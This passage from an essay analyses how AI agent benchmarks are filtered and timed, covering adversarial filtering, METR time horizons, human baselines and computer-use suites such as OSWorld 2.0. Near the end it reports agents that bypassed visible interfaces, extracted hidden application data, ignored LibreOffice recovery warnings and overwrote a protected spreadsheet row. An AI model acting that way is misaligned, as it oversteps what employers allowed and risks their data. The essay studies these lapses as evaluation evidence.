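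Adversarial filtering also raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers, because a model that answers such a question correctly appears to fail it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that a close review of 99 of the exam's physics questions found 16 with reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. Only about 19% of the 70,000 attempts got past the models. If every faulty question did, the filter multiplied their share by more than five, and a 3% fault rate among the submissions would have become 16% among those that passed. Human reviewers should then have caught some of the faulty questions, so the original rate may have been higher. The 99 questions were all text-only and needed several steps of reasoning, and other subjects may have fewer faults.

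### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google released a test of the opposite kind, made of questions that are easy for people. They started from widely shared social media posts about silly AI mistakes, worked out which abilities were involved, and wrote new questions for each. Their "virality criteria" required every original question to be simple and relatable, and a frontier model's failure on it to seem absurd. This is an unusually explicit filter for interest, though the questions are interesting because AI gets them wrong.

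The questions also had to pass an adversarial filter. Five models tried each question four times in May and June 2026, and a question stayed in if at least one of the 20 attempts was wrong. The finished exam has 544 prompts in groups of four, each with an original question and close variants. The five best of 18 models now answer 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on one try.

This filter selects questions that models failed, but it is so weak that models still do very well on them. If a model has a 97% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, it has a 46% chance (1 − 0.97²⁰) of making at least one mistake in 20 attempts, so nearly half of such questions would get in. Humanity's Last Exam required every model to fail. If five models each have a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, all five fail only 0.2% of the time. Both exams consist of questions that AI got wrong,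 but the first filter barely lowers the score, while the one used for Humanity's Last Exam pushes it close to zero.

Models have also improved since the filtering. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* mentions significant progress over the preceding six months and invites the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Adding these questions would lower scores again, and anyone comparing scores on the old and new versions would have to separate the effect of the new questions from any change in the models.

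The exam's main result is that the five best models averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on all the variants. This consistency score is closer to what a repetitive job requires than a single-try score is. But the questions are single prompts rather than jobs, and Kelly and colleagues picked them for being surprising, so the figure doesn't measure how often an agent would make a mistake in a day of ordinary data entry.

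Models do poorly on some other questions that are easy for people. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests visual tasks such as counting shapes or tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved 9 of 85 (10.6%). Most of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam also involved visual perception, so a suite's score depends heavily on its share of such questions.

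### Dropping tasks that people fail

Builders often also remove tasks that people can't do, as METR did with five SWAA tasks. That had little effect, but HellaSwag shows that this filter can raise models' scores a lot. About a third of its questions come from descriptions of videos. After the adversarial filtering, people got only 60% of these right and BERT 25.5%. Zellers and colleagues then had people review the questions in several rounds, replaced generated endings that sounded realistic, and kept the questions on which people agreed most. People's accuracy rose to 94%, and the large version of BERT scored 51.7% on this part of the finished test. Some of that rise comes from fixing faulty questions, since an ending that people find realistic arguably isn't wrong. The rest comes from removing questions that were sound but hard.

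The French quiz questions suggest that the effect is smaller when models and people find different things hard. Average model accuracy was 60% on beginner questions, 52% on intermediate ones and 48% on expert ones. If each level had the same number of questions, dropping the expert ones would raise the average from 53% to 56%. On topics the models didn't know, dropping them would barely change the average.

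Combining both filters, as HellaSwag did, selects tasks that people pass and models fail, so the 48-point gap between people and BERT was partly a product of the design. A benchmark built from tasks like multiplying long numbers in a few seconds could show a large gap in the models' favor. Such tests are useful for finding particular weaknesses, but the size of the gap doesn't show how people and AI compare on work in general.

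### Keeping tasks of middling difficulty

A builder who only wants to rank agents can drop most of the very easy and very hard tasks. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) used results from eight benchmarks to test the effect of running new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts had passed. This removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks in seven of the benchmarks. Across the six benchmarks with cost data, it would typically save a total of $447 per new agent.

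The rankings hardly changed. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, agreement between the reduced and full benchmarks averaged 0.94 and never fell below 0.87 in the main comparison. Random subsets of the same size sometimes scored as low as 0.54. The reduced benchmarks did better because the information a task gives about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the task's pass rate. This is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% but less than 0.05 at 95%.

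The rule can't give an absolute success rate because it makes very different benchmarks look alike. Suppose two benchmarks have 100 tasks each, and a typical agent passes 95% of easy tasks, 50% of medium ones and 5% of hard ones.

| | Easy | Middling | Hard | Score on all tasks | Score on middling tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First benchmark | 60 | 30 | 10 | 72.5% | 50% |
| Second benchmark | 10 | 30 | 60 | 27.5% | 50% |

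The typical agent gets 50% on both reduced versions. If the builder keeps updating the selection as agents improve, the typical agent will still score about 50%.

Ndzomga used a regression to estimate the full score from the reduced one. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the regression explained 90% of the variation in scores when predicting one new agent's score, but only 65% when the new agents also used unfamiliar software around the model. Ndzomga therefore recommends reporting rankings and not using the rule for claims about absolute capability. The rule also needs enough middling tasks, and SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, had only about four among its 65.

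Keeping only the hardest tasks worked very badly. Agreement with the full ranking fell to 0.64, because most agents fail those tasks and the few successes are largely luck. This fits what Phang and colleagues found with adversarial filtering. A suite made very hard to last for years may at first distinguish poorly between current models.

Ndzomga's test compares the ranking from each reduced benchmark with the ranking from the full benchmark, whose tasks have already been through all the earlier filters. If one agent is better at programming puzzles and another at routine maintenance, a benchmark of puzzles can rank them in the wrong order for a maintenance team, and the reduced version will repeat the mistake.

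### Real records and benchmark tasks

Wu and colleagues based 94 of their 240 tasks on real records, such as accident reports and clinical cases, and adapted the other 146 from existing benchmarks and datasets. Models scored an average of 10.4 points lower on the adapted tasks (95% interval 6.2 to 14.4). Scores on the two groups correlated almost perfectly (r = 0.99), and about 96% of pairs of results were in the same order in both groups. So in this suite, the source of the tasks affected how high the scores were but had little influence on which model did better.

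A correlation of 0.99 is not very surprising here, because overall scores ranged from 19% to 82%, and almost any two reasonable tests would agree about models that far apart. Some of the 10.4-point gap in difficulty could also come from the subject of the tasks rather than their source. The hardest kinds of task, negotiations and team decisions, came from datasets, while the easiest, accident reports, were real records. Wu and colleagues also scored each model only on tasks it could solve by itself, so the comparison mostly concerns handling difficult teammates and is weaker evidence about whether benchmark builders choose harder work.

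The real records don't represent ordinary days either. Investigators write a report because an aircraft crashed or a chemical plant exploded, and doctors publish a case because it was unusual, so these tasks were also selected for interest. Comparing the two groups therefore can't show what happens when suites leave out dull work, because both groups leave it out.

### Interest apart from difficulty

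None of these studies measures the effect of interest. Adversarial filtering and the 30–70% rule select tasks by pass rate, which can be high or low whether or not a task is interesting. Humanity's First Exam rated its questions for interest but included only those that met all its criteria, so it has no dull questions for comparison. The evidence that difficulty filters change scores is strong. The claim that leaving out dull work makes benchmarks understate AI ability rests mainly on the assumption that dull work is easy for agents. That assumption is plausible for updating a library but doubtful for reading 200 badly scanned forms.

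To test this directly, researchers could collect tasks from people's working days, ask the workers how dull each one was, and compare agents' success on dull and interesting tasks that take people equally long and are equally easy to check. Reconciling two lists of invoices and finding a bug, for instance, might each take half an hour. Kelly and colleagues could run a smaller version with any candidate questions they rejected only because a failure wouldn't have been shocking. Those questions are just as simple for people as the ones they kept, so a difference in scores would come from selecting for surprising failures.

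## Using tasks that need little background knowledge, and timing people on them

METR times most of its tasks by hiring contractors who have never seen them. The contractors have to be able to start at once, because weeks of onboarding for every task would cost far too much. The comparison with AI also has to be fair, so METR generally gives people and agents the same instructions and tools. A task that depends on years of experience at one company meets neither requirement.

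Kwa and colleagues call this kind of background knowledge "context", which they define as information that experienced employees use but that the task description doesn't contain and most outside experts don't have. In their example, a maintainer fixing a bug in a software package can guess the cause from past bugs, find the faulty code quickly, and choose between a quick patch and a thorough fix because they know the organisation's priorities. Context would include knowing that the same function broke last spring, but not expertise such as knowing Python well, which contractors also have.

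### Insiders, outsiders and the length of a task

A maintainer might fix such a bug in 10 minutes while a skilled outsider needs two hours (the figures are invented). If a benchmark's builder leaves the bug out, the benchmark loses the kind of work on which employees have their largest advantage over agents. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* raises this objection, arguing that people probably use context to their advantage in real work. If the builder instead includes the bug and times the outsider, an agent that fixes it gets credit for two hours of work, although it has saved the employer 10 minutes.

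Leaving out bugs that need context raises agents' success rate if they do worse on such work, and using an outsider's time raises their time horizon even if the success rate stays the same. Both choices make agents look better in a comparison with employees. The outsider's time is the right one for a comparison with new hires or freelancers, which is how METR recommends reading its results. A two-hour task in its suite is one that a new hire or freelance contractor could finish in two hours, and someone who already knows the project might need much less.

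Self-contained tasks limit the problem, since the instructions cover nearly everything an insider would know about them. But outsiders still spend some time getting oriented. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baseline attempts and found that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to do port forwarding. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. For the SWAA tasks, which last seconds, METR started the clock only after people had read the general instructions.

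Time spent reading may be one reason why human time is a poor guide to difficulty on short tasks. Two ten-minute tasks may differ a lot in difficulty if one is mostly reading and the other is mostly work. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks, using a method that estimates each task's difficulty for AI instead of assuming that it rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. But reading is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because difficulty stays nearly flat well past 15 minutes.

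### METR's test on its own code

Kwa and colleagues also tested agents and contractors on work that nobody had designed for outsiders. They took five recent issues from one of METR's internal repositories and split one into two tasks because it described two separate jobs. METR's staff had to resolve these issues anyway. The results didn't have to be gradable by a program, and the models could not have seen the solutions in training.

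The repository's maintainers graded each solution as if they were reviewing a colleague's code. A solution scored 0 if it was wrong and needed fundamental changes, 0.25 if it needed minor changes before merging, 0.75 if they could merge it despite small quibbles, and 1 if they could merge it as it was. The agents' scores below are averages over 5 to 12 attempts.

| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
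|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, first part | 235 min | none | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 20 min | none | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

On four issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Each issue had only one contractor time, and the contractor's version of issue 9 differed slightly from the original. The low end of the range is also too low, because on issue 8 the maintainer finished a solution in 20 minutes, while the contractor spent 113 minutes on one that still needed changes.

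Kwa and colleagues concluded that the agents' results fitted contractor time better than maintainer time. A rough calculation for o1 supports this. Given o1's 39-minute horizon and a β of 0.86, the horizon formula predicts an average success rate on the four issues of about 80% using maintainer times and about 33% using contractor times. Its average score was 0.43. o1 also did well on the two issues that took contractors the least time and failed the other two, whereas maintainer time doesn't separate issue 11, which o1 always failed, from two issues it usually solved. But with four issues, an ordering like this could easily occur by chance, and all three models date from 2024.

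Issue 11 shows how misleading an insider's time can be. The task was to add simple comments to 10 Python files. A maintainer who knew what the files did needed less than five minutes, a contractor needed an hour and a half, and the agents did not fully succeed in any of about 30 attempts.

However, the contractors and the agents struggled for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the tools or methods, and asked, for example, "what is DVC?" (a program for tracking versions of data). The models had this knowledge but had trouble with the larger context of a real code base. So contractor time may have matched the agents' results partly by coincidence. A model that could navigate a project would do better on these issues, but contractors would still have to look up the same tools.

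Context helped with grading as well. When METR had contractors score the solutions, their scores had correlations of 50–60%, compared with 88–91% for maintainers. Contractors also took an average of 8 minutes per solution, while maintainers took 3.5. Using outside graders may therefore take longer and produce noisier scores, at least for code that belongs to a larger project.

### From contractor hours to maintainer hours

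Suppose an agent has a 10-hour horizon on METR's suite. If its success on ordinary issues depends on contractor time in the same way, it should complete half of the issues that take contractors 10 hours. Contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, so a maintainer would need about 0.6 to 2 hours for the same issues. A manager deciding which of an experienced employee's jobs the agent could take over should look at jobs of this length, and expect half of the attempts to fail.

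This conversion applies to work inside an existing project. It doesn't mean that METR's own tasks are 5 to 18 times too long, because METR chose tasks that need little context, and no maintainer has a similar advantage on them.

The ratio may also be smaller for longer jobs, because a contractor has to learn how a project is organised only once, whether the job takes five minutes or five days. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as their forecasting threshold partly because new hires begin to produce economic value around then. An AI with a one-month horizon might therefore be able to pick up context as a human employee does.

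We can't tell from the repository data how quickly the ratio shrinks. Contractors took 81 minutes on average for the three five-minute issues, and one spent 113 minutes on the 20-minute issue without finishing it. A straight line through these two points implies that contractors need a fixed 70 minutes or so, plus 2.1 minutes for each minute a maintainer needs. A 10-hour job for a contractor would then take a maintainer about four hours. If finishing the 20-minute issue had taken twice as long, the same calculation would give about one hour. Because one unfinished attempt changes the estimate this much, the range of 0.6 to 2 hours is only an illustration.

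Time estimates on other benchmarks can fall between the two extremes. The annotators of SWE-bench Verified estimated times for an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's baseliners lacked that familiarity and, as described earlier, mostly took longer than the annotators expected. A time horizon based on SWE-bench Verified therefore assumes more familiarity with the code than METR's does, so comparing the two directly mixes a difference in agents' success with a difference in what people knew at the start.

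### Who the baseliners are

Baseliners differ in skill as well as context. Witkin objects that METR's human sample is small, biased and badly paid for its purpose. For HCAST, METR recruited 140 people, mostly through its employees' professional networks, who made 563 attempts, about four each. Witkin estimates that METR's time horizon study used around three successful attempts per task, and argues that nobody can generalise from such a sample to all software engineers.

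Three people per task is certainly few. METR estimates that a single baseline time is usually within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that the average of three independent attempts would usually be within a factor of 1.8. In a January note that doesn't mention Witkin, METR accepts that tasks have few baselines but reports that adding random errors to the times hardly changed the trend. METR also argues that task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so even errors that grew with length would have little effect on the doubling time. This is a good defence of the trend, but it doesn't make the time for any one task more accurate.

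The bias is harder to judge, because it depends on whom the baseliners should represent. Witkin is right that they don't represent software engineers in general, but Kwa and colleagues think they are probably much more skilled than the average engineer. If so, a random sample of engineers would take longer, which would raise agents' horizons and make agents look more capable. According to the January note, top engineers, such as employees of AI labs, would be faster than the baseliners. Lab employees are the more relevant group for forecasting whether agents can take over AI research, and METR's times would be too long for that purpose.

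Witkin's objection to the pay implies a bias in the opposite direction. Baseliners earned $50–$100 an hour, so they made more money by working slowly. METR tried to offset this with two bonuses. Anyone who succeeded got half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time baseliners had spent on the task, and the fastest got a further bonus at the full rate.

For example, a baseliner paid $80 an hour for a task that takes five hours on average could earn a $200 success bonus and a $400 speed bonus. Stretching a four-hour solution to six hours earns an extra $160 in wages, so it pays only if it reduces the chance of being fastest by less than 40 percentage points. It doesn't pay at all if METR has other work to offer for those two hours. But a baseliner who is already behind has little chance of the speed bonus, so has less reason to hurry. Kwa and colleagues describe a different problem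 with the pay. People could earn more on tasks they expected to complete, so they had a reason to guess quickly on a hard task, or give up early, and move on.

Other benchmarks don't necessarily have better human data. METR compared trends in several fields and found similar growth, but Witkin replied in a later comment on Transformer, which published the essay, that many of the times in those benchmarks are annotators' guesses. Similar growth across benchmarks is weaker evidence if they share the same faults.

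### Attempts that failed

METR excludes failed attempts when it estimates how long a task takes people. Suppose two people finish a task in 4 and 6 hours, and a third fails after 8. METR takes the geometric mean of the two successful times, which is 4.9 hours. If the third person would have succeeded after 16 hours, including that time would raise the estimate to 7.3 hours.

Whether to make such a correction depends on why people fail. Kwa and colleagues say that many of those who failed lacked expertise the task required, or gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or an interruption. If someone leaves after 20 minutes for an easier task, we learn little about how long the first one takes. But other people fail because of difficulties that agents face too, such as a task that requires some guessing. Leaving out these failures makes the task look shorter and the agent less capable.

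METR could also have scored people the same way as models. Kwa and colleagues tried this and got a human time horizon of about 1.5 hours. They had expected around 8 hours, because that was the longest time they paid people to spend on a task. They think the pay scheme made the figure artificially low.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for using the baseliners' success rates anyway. It measures the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than people, the point where the model's success curve crosses the human one. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

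Much of that speed comes from the slopes of the two curves. If the model's slope β and the human slope β′ both stay fixed, the logarithm of the crossing point grows β / (β − β′) times as fast as the logarithm of the model's horizon. When the slopes are similar, the curves are nearly parallel, so a small improvement in the model moves the crossing point a long way. The ratio of 6.8 to 1.9 is about 3.6, which would require the human slope to be about 72% of the model's. Each baseliner who gave up on a long task for a better-paid one makes the human curve steeper and moves the crossing point further out. The measure is useful, but it depends heavily on the part of METR's human data that METR trusts least.

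ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, published in November 2026, keeps METR's 50% threshold but corrects the task lengths. Counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47% but hardly changed doubling times. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error in those times would have a much larger effect. If every baseliner differed from the typical person in the same direction, and by as much as people usually differ from one another, horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

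The reanalysis's correction for failures would raise the best models' horizons by 28–47%, while METR's rough correction for noise in the recorded times would lower them by about 30%. Applying both would leave the horizons between 10% lower and 3% higher. The errors may not cancel, because METR's correction is very uncertain and the two analyses may overlap. Still, the reanalysis alone is not a good reason to add 28–47% to METR's published horizons. METR also checked separately for exaggerated task lengths by capping every length at eight hours, which lowered recent models' horizons by only 10–15%.

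ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test one bias that might change the trend, and asked METR for that data. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest baseliners. If so, the recorded times for the longest tasks would be too short relative to those for easier tasks, and progress would look too slow. For example, if horizons appeared to grow from 10 minutes to 10 hours (5.9 doublings), but the times at the upper end were too short by a factor of 2.3, the true growth would be 7.1 doublings and the doubling time would be 17% shorter.

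Researchers' estimates of task length could cause a similar error in either direction. Tom Cunningham, a colleague credited in METR's January note, pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. METR's revised suite (2026) has the same weakness.

### Agents that can read the whole project

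The repository test may underestimate current agents, which can search an entire code base and its history in minutes. In the maintainer example, an agent can read the code and usually find past bugs in the issue tracker, but the organisation's priorities may not be written down.

If agents can absorb written context this quickly, contractor time overstates how hard a job inside a project is for them. The contractor presumably spent much of the 93 minutes on issue 11 learning what the files did. An agent that could learn this in seconds would face a task closer to the one the maintainer finished in five minutes. It would do better on ordinary issues than its horizon on METR's suite predicts, and the converted estimate of 0.6–2 maintainer hours would be too low.

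However, agents don't always use the information available to them. Kwa and colleagues describe a task that required agents to use an unfamiliar programming interface. The instructions pointed them to a local file that explained it, but they typically guessed at the commands and opened the file only after getting an error. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well behave differently. METR could check by repeating the repository test with current agents and more than four issues, giving some agents only the code and others the full history as well.

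*JarvisBench* (Chen and Chen, 2026) varied access to the other kind of context, which only the user has. It ran agents on 20 single-agent tasks and 10 multi-agent projects. Each task gave the agent enough information to do substantial work, but at some point the agent faced a decision that depended on the user's preferences, authority or private knowledge. In one condition, the user was unavailable after the first request. In the other, a second model called Jarvis watched the work and could pause it to ask the user a question. A language model with a fixed profile played the user.

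Every agent with results in both conditions did better with Jarvis, by 4.9 to 24.7 points out of 100 on single-agent tasks and by 12.5 to 28.2 points on the projects. Claude Opus 5.0 rose from 58.1 to 77.7 on the single-agent tasks, with an average of less than one question per task. Without Jarvis, all six agents scored between 51 and 59 on these tasks, even though they differ in general ability. This suggests that the missing information held them all back, and that a stronger model can't work out what a user wants on its own.

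Choosing when to ask questions mattered too. Chen and Chen kept Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent and changed the model that played Jarvis, giving each one access to the same user. Gains on single-agent tasks ranged from 11.4 to 24.1 points, and asking more questions didn't necessarily help. GPT-5.6-Sol produced the largest gain with 0.70 questions per task, while GPT-OSS-120B asked 0.85 for a gain of 12.3 points.

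These gains are larger than they would be on average work. Chen and Chen picked and adapted their tasks from more than 2,000 candidates so that each would require the user's judgement, and part of the score depends on matching the user's decision. If a fifth of an office's tasks contained such a decision and asking the user added 20 points on those, the average gain across all tasks would be 4 points. That fraction probably varies a lot between jobs, and it can't be estimated from a suite of self-contained tasks, because the suite's builders have already put everything the agent needs into the instructions.

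## Leaving out graphical interfaces

Even an agent that knows everything about a job may have to click through a booking form to finish it. METR's suite mostly avoids such graphical steps because METR preferred tasks that agents can complete through code, commands and text.

This filter differs from the others because language models handle text best. Suite builders prefer checkable tasks because they are easy to grade, and self-contained tasks because outsiders can attempt them. If agents do better on those tasks, that is a side effect. But a builder who prefers text tasks because models are good with text is choosing tasks partly by the agent's expected success. In the formula for the selection effect, π then depends directly on p, and the score is too high if the builder is right about which tasks are hard for models. Adversarial filtering also selects on p, but it keeps the tasks that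 models fail.

Leaving out graphical interfaces can still be reasonable. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that OSWorld's creators traced 75% of failures on the benchmark, which tests everyday tasks on a Linux desktop, to inaccurate mouse clicks. An agent that can't click the right button never gets far enough to show whether it can plan a long project, so a text-only suite may measure planning better, although its score doesn't cover jobs that require clicking.

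### Cost, repeatability and grading

Graphical tasks take a lot of work to build. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 300 tasks on desktop computers, phones and the web. Thirty graduate students spent about 2,800 hours writing and checking them, or more than nine hours per task. The macOS and iOS tasks also need Apple hardware.

Running the agents can be expensive too. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a successor to OSWorld with 108 much longer tasks, reports a cost of about $72 per task for its best-scoring agent. At that rate, one pass through the benchmark costs about $7,800, and six runs per task, METR's usual number, would cost about $47,000. Much of this cost probably comes from the length of the tasks and the model's heavy reasoning rather than from the graphical interface.

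The OSWorld 2.0 team built its own versions of 31 web services, including email and banking, to avoid relying on live websites. Shen and colleagues wrote 18 applications, which 180 of their tasks use. Timing can still affect the result. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, a pop-up moves around the screen, and its close button has moved by the time the agent clicks.

Graphical tasks are harder to grade because the result may be spread over several applications. OSWorld 2.0 checks an average of 27 conditions per task, and a language model awards about 12% of the points, for example by judging whether an edited image looks right.

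### METR's comparison of domains in 2025

In July 2025, METR estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks. Where it had only an overall score, it assumed the same slope β as on its own suite and looked for the horizon that would produce that score.

For software, mathematics contests and science questions, horizons ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every 2 to 6 months. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, or 1 to 2.5 minutes compared with about 100 minutes for software. METR found that computer use was improving about as fast as software but was roughly two years behind. That lag is consistent with the gap in horizons, since a 40- to 100-fold increase takes 21 to 27 months at one doubling every four months.

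The gap was much larger than the factor of ten that Kwa guessed for most other software tasks, although many OSWorld tasks are office work rather than software development. The size of the gap was also very uncertain, because METR took human times for OSWorld from the length of demonstrations and had no results for individual tasks. Poor clicking could not fully explain the gap, because agents had similarly short horizons on WebArena, where they could read web pages as text.

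### How much of OSWorld needs the screen

Epoch AI audited OSWorld to find out what its scores measure. One author inspected all 361 tasks, and another checked a random sample.

About 15% of OSWorld's tasks, such as force-quitting a frozen word processor, need only a terminal. In another 30%, an agent can replace much of the clicking with scripts. In one task, the agent must fill each blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but an agent can write a few lines of Python. OSWorld checks only the final state of the machine, so both methods pass.

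A benchmark can appear to test graphical work while requiring little of it. An agent that solved all the tasks that can be done mostly without the graphical interface, and no others, would score 45%. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* reported that the best systems scored a little over 40%, on tasks that took people a median of 112 seconds. Those systems may well have used the screen successfully, but readers can't tell from the overall scores.

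The audit also found serious errors in about 10% of tasks. For example, the instructions for one task are to find rental cars available from the 10th to the 11th of the month, but the grader also requires pickup and return at noon, which isn't in the instructions. About another 10% of tasks depend on live websites. The OSWorld team has repaired many tasks, rewriting most of the instructions in July 2025 and about a tenth of them since. These repairs improve the benchmark, but they make scores harder to compare over time because they may account for some of the rise.

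OpenAI lists Agents' Last Exam first among its computer-use results for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 59.3%. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 on the exam by 5.5 points. But *OSWorld 2.0* points out that only 34% of the exam's public tasks name graphical software as the main tool, so the lead could come entirely from the other 66%.

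### Computer-use scores in late 2026

On short Linux tasks, the gap has closed. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August, in a category for models without extra coding tools. The best system of any kind scored 90.2%. People scored about 72% on the original OSWorld. Even if Fable 5 solved all of the 45% of tasks that Epoch AI considers scriptable, it must also have solved about three quarters of the rest ((86 − 45) / 55 = 75%), so it can clearly use a graphical interface.

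Results on other systems are much less even. Shen and colleagues tested agents that could see only screenshots, on tasks that took people an average of 201 seconds. The best agent overall, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 68.5% of them, while people succeeded on 77.3%.

| Platform | People | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% | 95.8% |
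| Android | 72.6% | 81.3% | 77.1% | 66.7% |
| Web | 76.9% | 70.8% | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| Windows | 78.4% | 62.5% | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| macOS | 79.8% | 54.2% | 50.0% | 39.6% |
| iOS | 75.2% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 18.8% |

With 48 tasks per platform, a score near 50% could be off by about 14 points, but the gaps on macOS and iOS are larger. These results suggest that OSWorld's focus on Linux matters a lot, although Epoch AI had thought it was probably not a big problem, partly because training on one operating system improves performance on others. Linux is the natural choice for a benchmark because it is free and easy to copy, but it is also where agents do best. So even a benchmark made entirely of graphical tasks can overstate how well agents would do on the computers in most offices.

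Agents are also far from reliable on long graphical tasks. The median OSWorld 2.0 task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In June 2026, the best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks but earned 54.8% of the available credit. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, full completion means passing every check. If each task had 27 independent checks, an agent would need to pass each one 97.5% of the time to complete half of the tasks.

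Scores have risen since then. OpenAI reports 72.6% partial credit for GPT-6 Astra on the subset of tasks that work without internet access. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% partial credit and 41.7% full completion, but notes that Anthropic modified the tasks and grading.

Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of 1.6-hour tasks, which implies a computer-use horizon of roughly 20 minutes by the horizon formula with a β of 0.86. METR's estimate for the earlier Opus 4.6 on software was about 14.5 hours, more than 40 times as long. If the computer-use horizon was 1 to 2.5 minutes in March 2025 and doubled every four months, it would have reached 13 to 34 minutes by June 2026. Computer use therefore seems to have improved about as quickly as METR's 2025 trend implied, but it has not caught up with software. Fable 5.1's result would imply a computer-use horizon of about 65 minutes, but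 METR considers its own software measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the current ratio between the two horizons is hard to estimate.

Even the 20-minute figure may be too high. The same calculation gives the slightly weaker Opus 4.7 a horizon of about 17 minutes. This implies it should complete nearly 40% of half-hour tasks, but Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed only 20–24% of tasks under 45 minutes. The OSWorld 2.0 team concludes that trends in software horizons apply only partly to computer use, because some tasks that are quick for people remain hard for agents.

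The graphical interface accounts for only some of these failures. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, agents mostly fail because they lose track of requirements, miss messages that arrive during the task, guess instead of asking the user, or don't check their work. A text-only suite with the same demands might be nearly as hard. Locating things on a screen is also much less of an obstacle than it was. GPT-6 Astra scores 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests this skill. Part of the gap between METR's suite and OSWorld 2.0 therefore comes from other differences between the tasks, such as changing conditions and missing information.

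### Reaching the same result through code

An employer who wants blank cells filled in a spreadsheet has little reason to care whether the agent clicked or ran a script, as long as the result is the same. A test that forced the agent to use the mouse would understate its usefulness. On OSWorld 2.0, 78% of GPT-5.5's effort went to code, files and other programmatic methods. The model scored zero on only 19% of the tasks, the lowest share among the models in that analysis.

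This argument holds only if the agent can use the software without its graphical interface. If a hospital provides access to its records only through a remote desktop, the agent has to read the screen and click. The same is true of a phone app that scripts can't control.

Code can also produce something that only resembles the right result. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, GPT-5.5 edited a purchasing workbook's underlying data directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases. Another task required an animated transition in a presentation, and GPT-5.5 produced a series of rendered images instead. The images might look right during the talk, but a colleague couldn't easily edit the animation afterwards.

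Employers sometimes have good reasons to want an agent to use the normal interface, which may contain warnings or limit what a user can see. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their OSWorld 2.0 runs and extracted hidden application data in about 14%. One agent repeatedly shut down LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. A grader that checks only the final file could give full marks for work that an employer would have forbidden.

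The relevant quantity is therefore the share of steps that can acceptably be done only through a graphical interface. This share can be much smaller than the share people now do by clicking, and it depends on the employer's software and rules. None of these benchmarks measures it for work in general.

### How screen-only steps change the score for a job

Suppose a job has 20 steps, and an agent that fails any step can't recover and fails the job. For illustration, assume that the agent succeeds on 99% of steps it can do through text or code and 95% of screen-only steps, and that failures are independent. If k steps are screen-only, the chance of completing the job is 0.99^(20 − k) · 0.95^k.

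| Screen-only steps | Share of the job | Chance of completing the job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 81.8% |
| 2 | 10% | 75.3% |
| 5 | 25% | 66.5% |
| 10 | 50% | 54.1% |
| 20 | 100% | 35.8% |

The agent would score 82% on a text-only suite of such jobs, which is 15 points higher than its chance of completing a job with five screen-only steps. If the employer gave it scripting access for four of those five steps, that chance would rise to 78.5% without any improvement in the model. But if the agent could never do the fifth step, perhaps because it requires closing a moving pop-up, it would fail the job every time.

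The bias can also hide progress. If the next model succeeds on 98% of screen-only steps and is no better at text, the chance of completing a job with ten steps of each kind rises from 54% to 74%, but the score on the text-only suite stays at 82%.

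## Testing a finished suite for bias

Someone who receives a finished suite can look for signs of bias in its tasks and results, even though they can't redo the choices that produced it. It makes sense to start with the easiest check, which requires only the task list, and end with the hardest, which requires fresh work from real projects.

### Counting tasks by length and type

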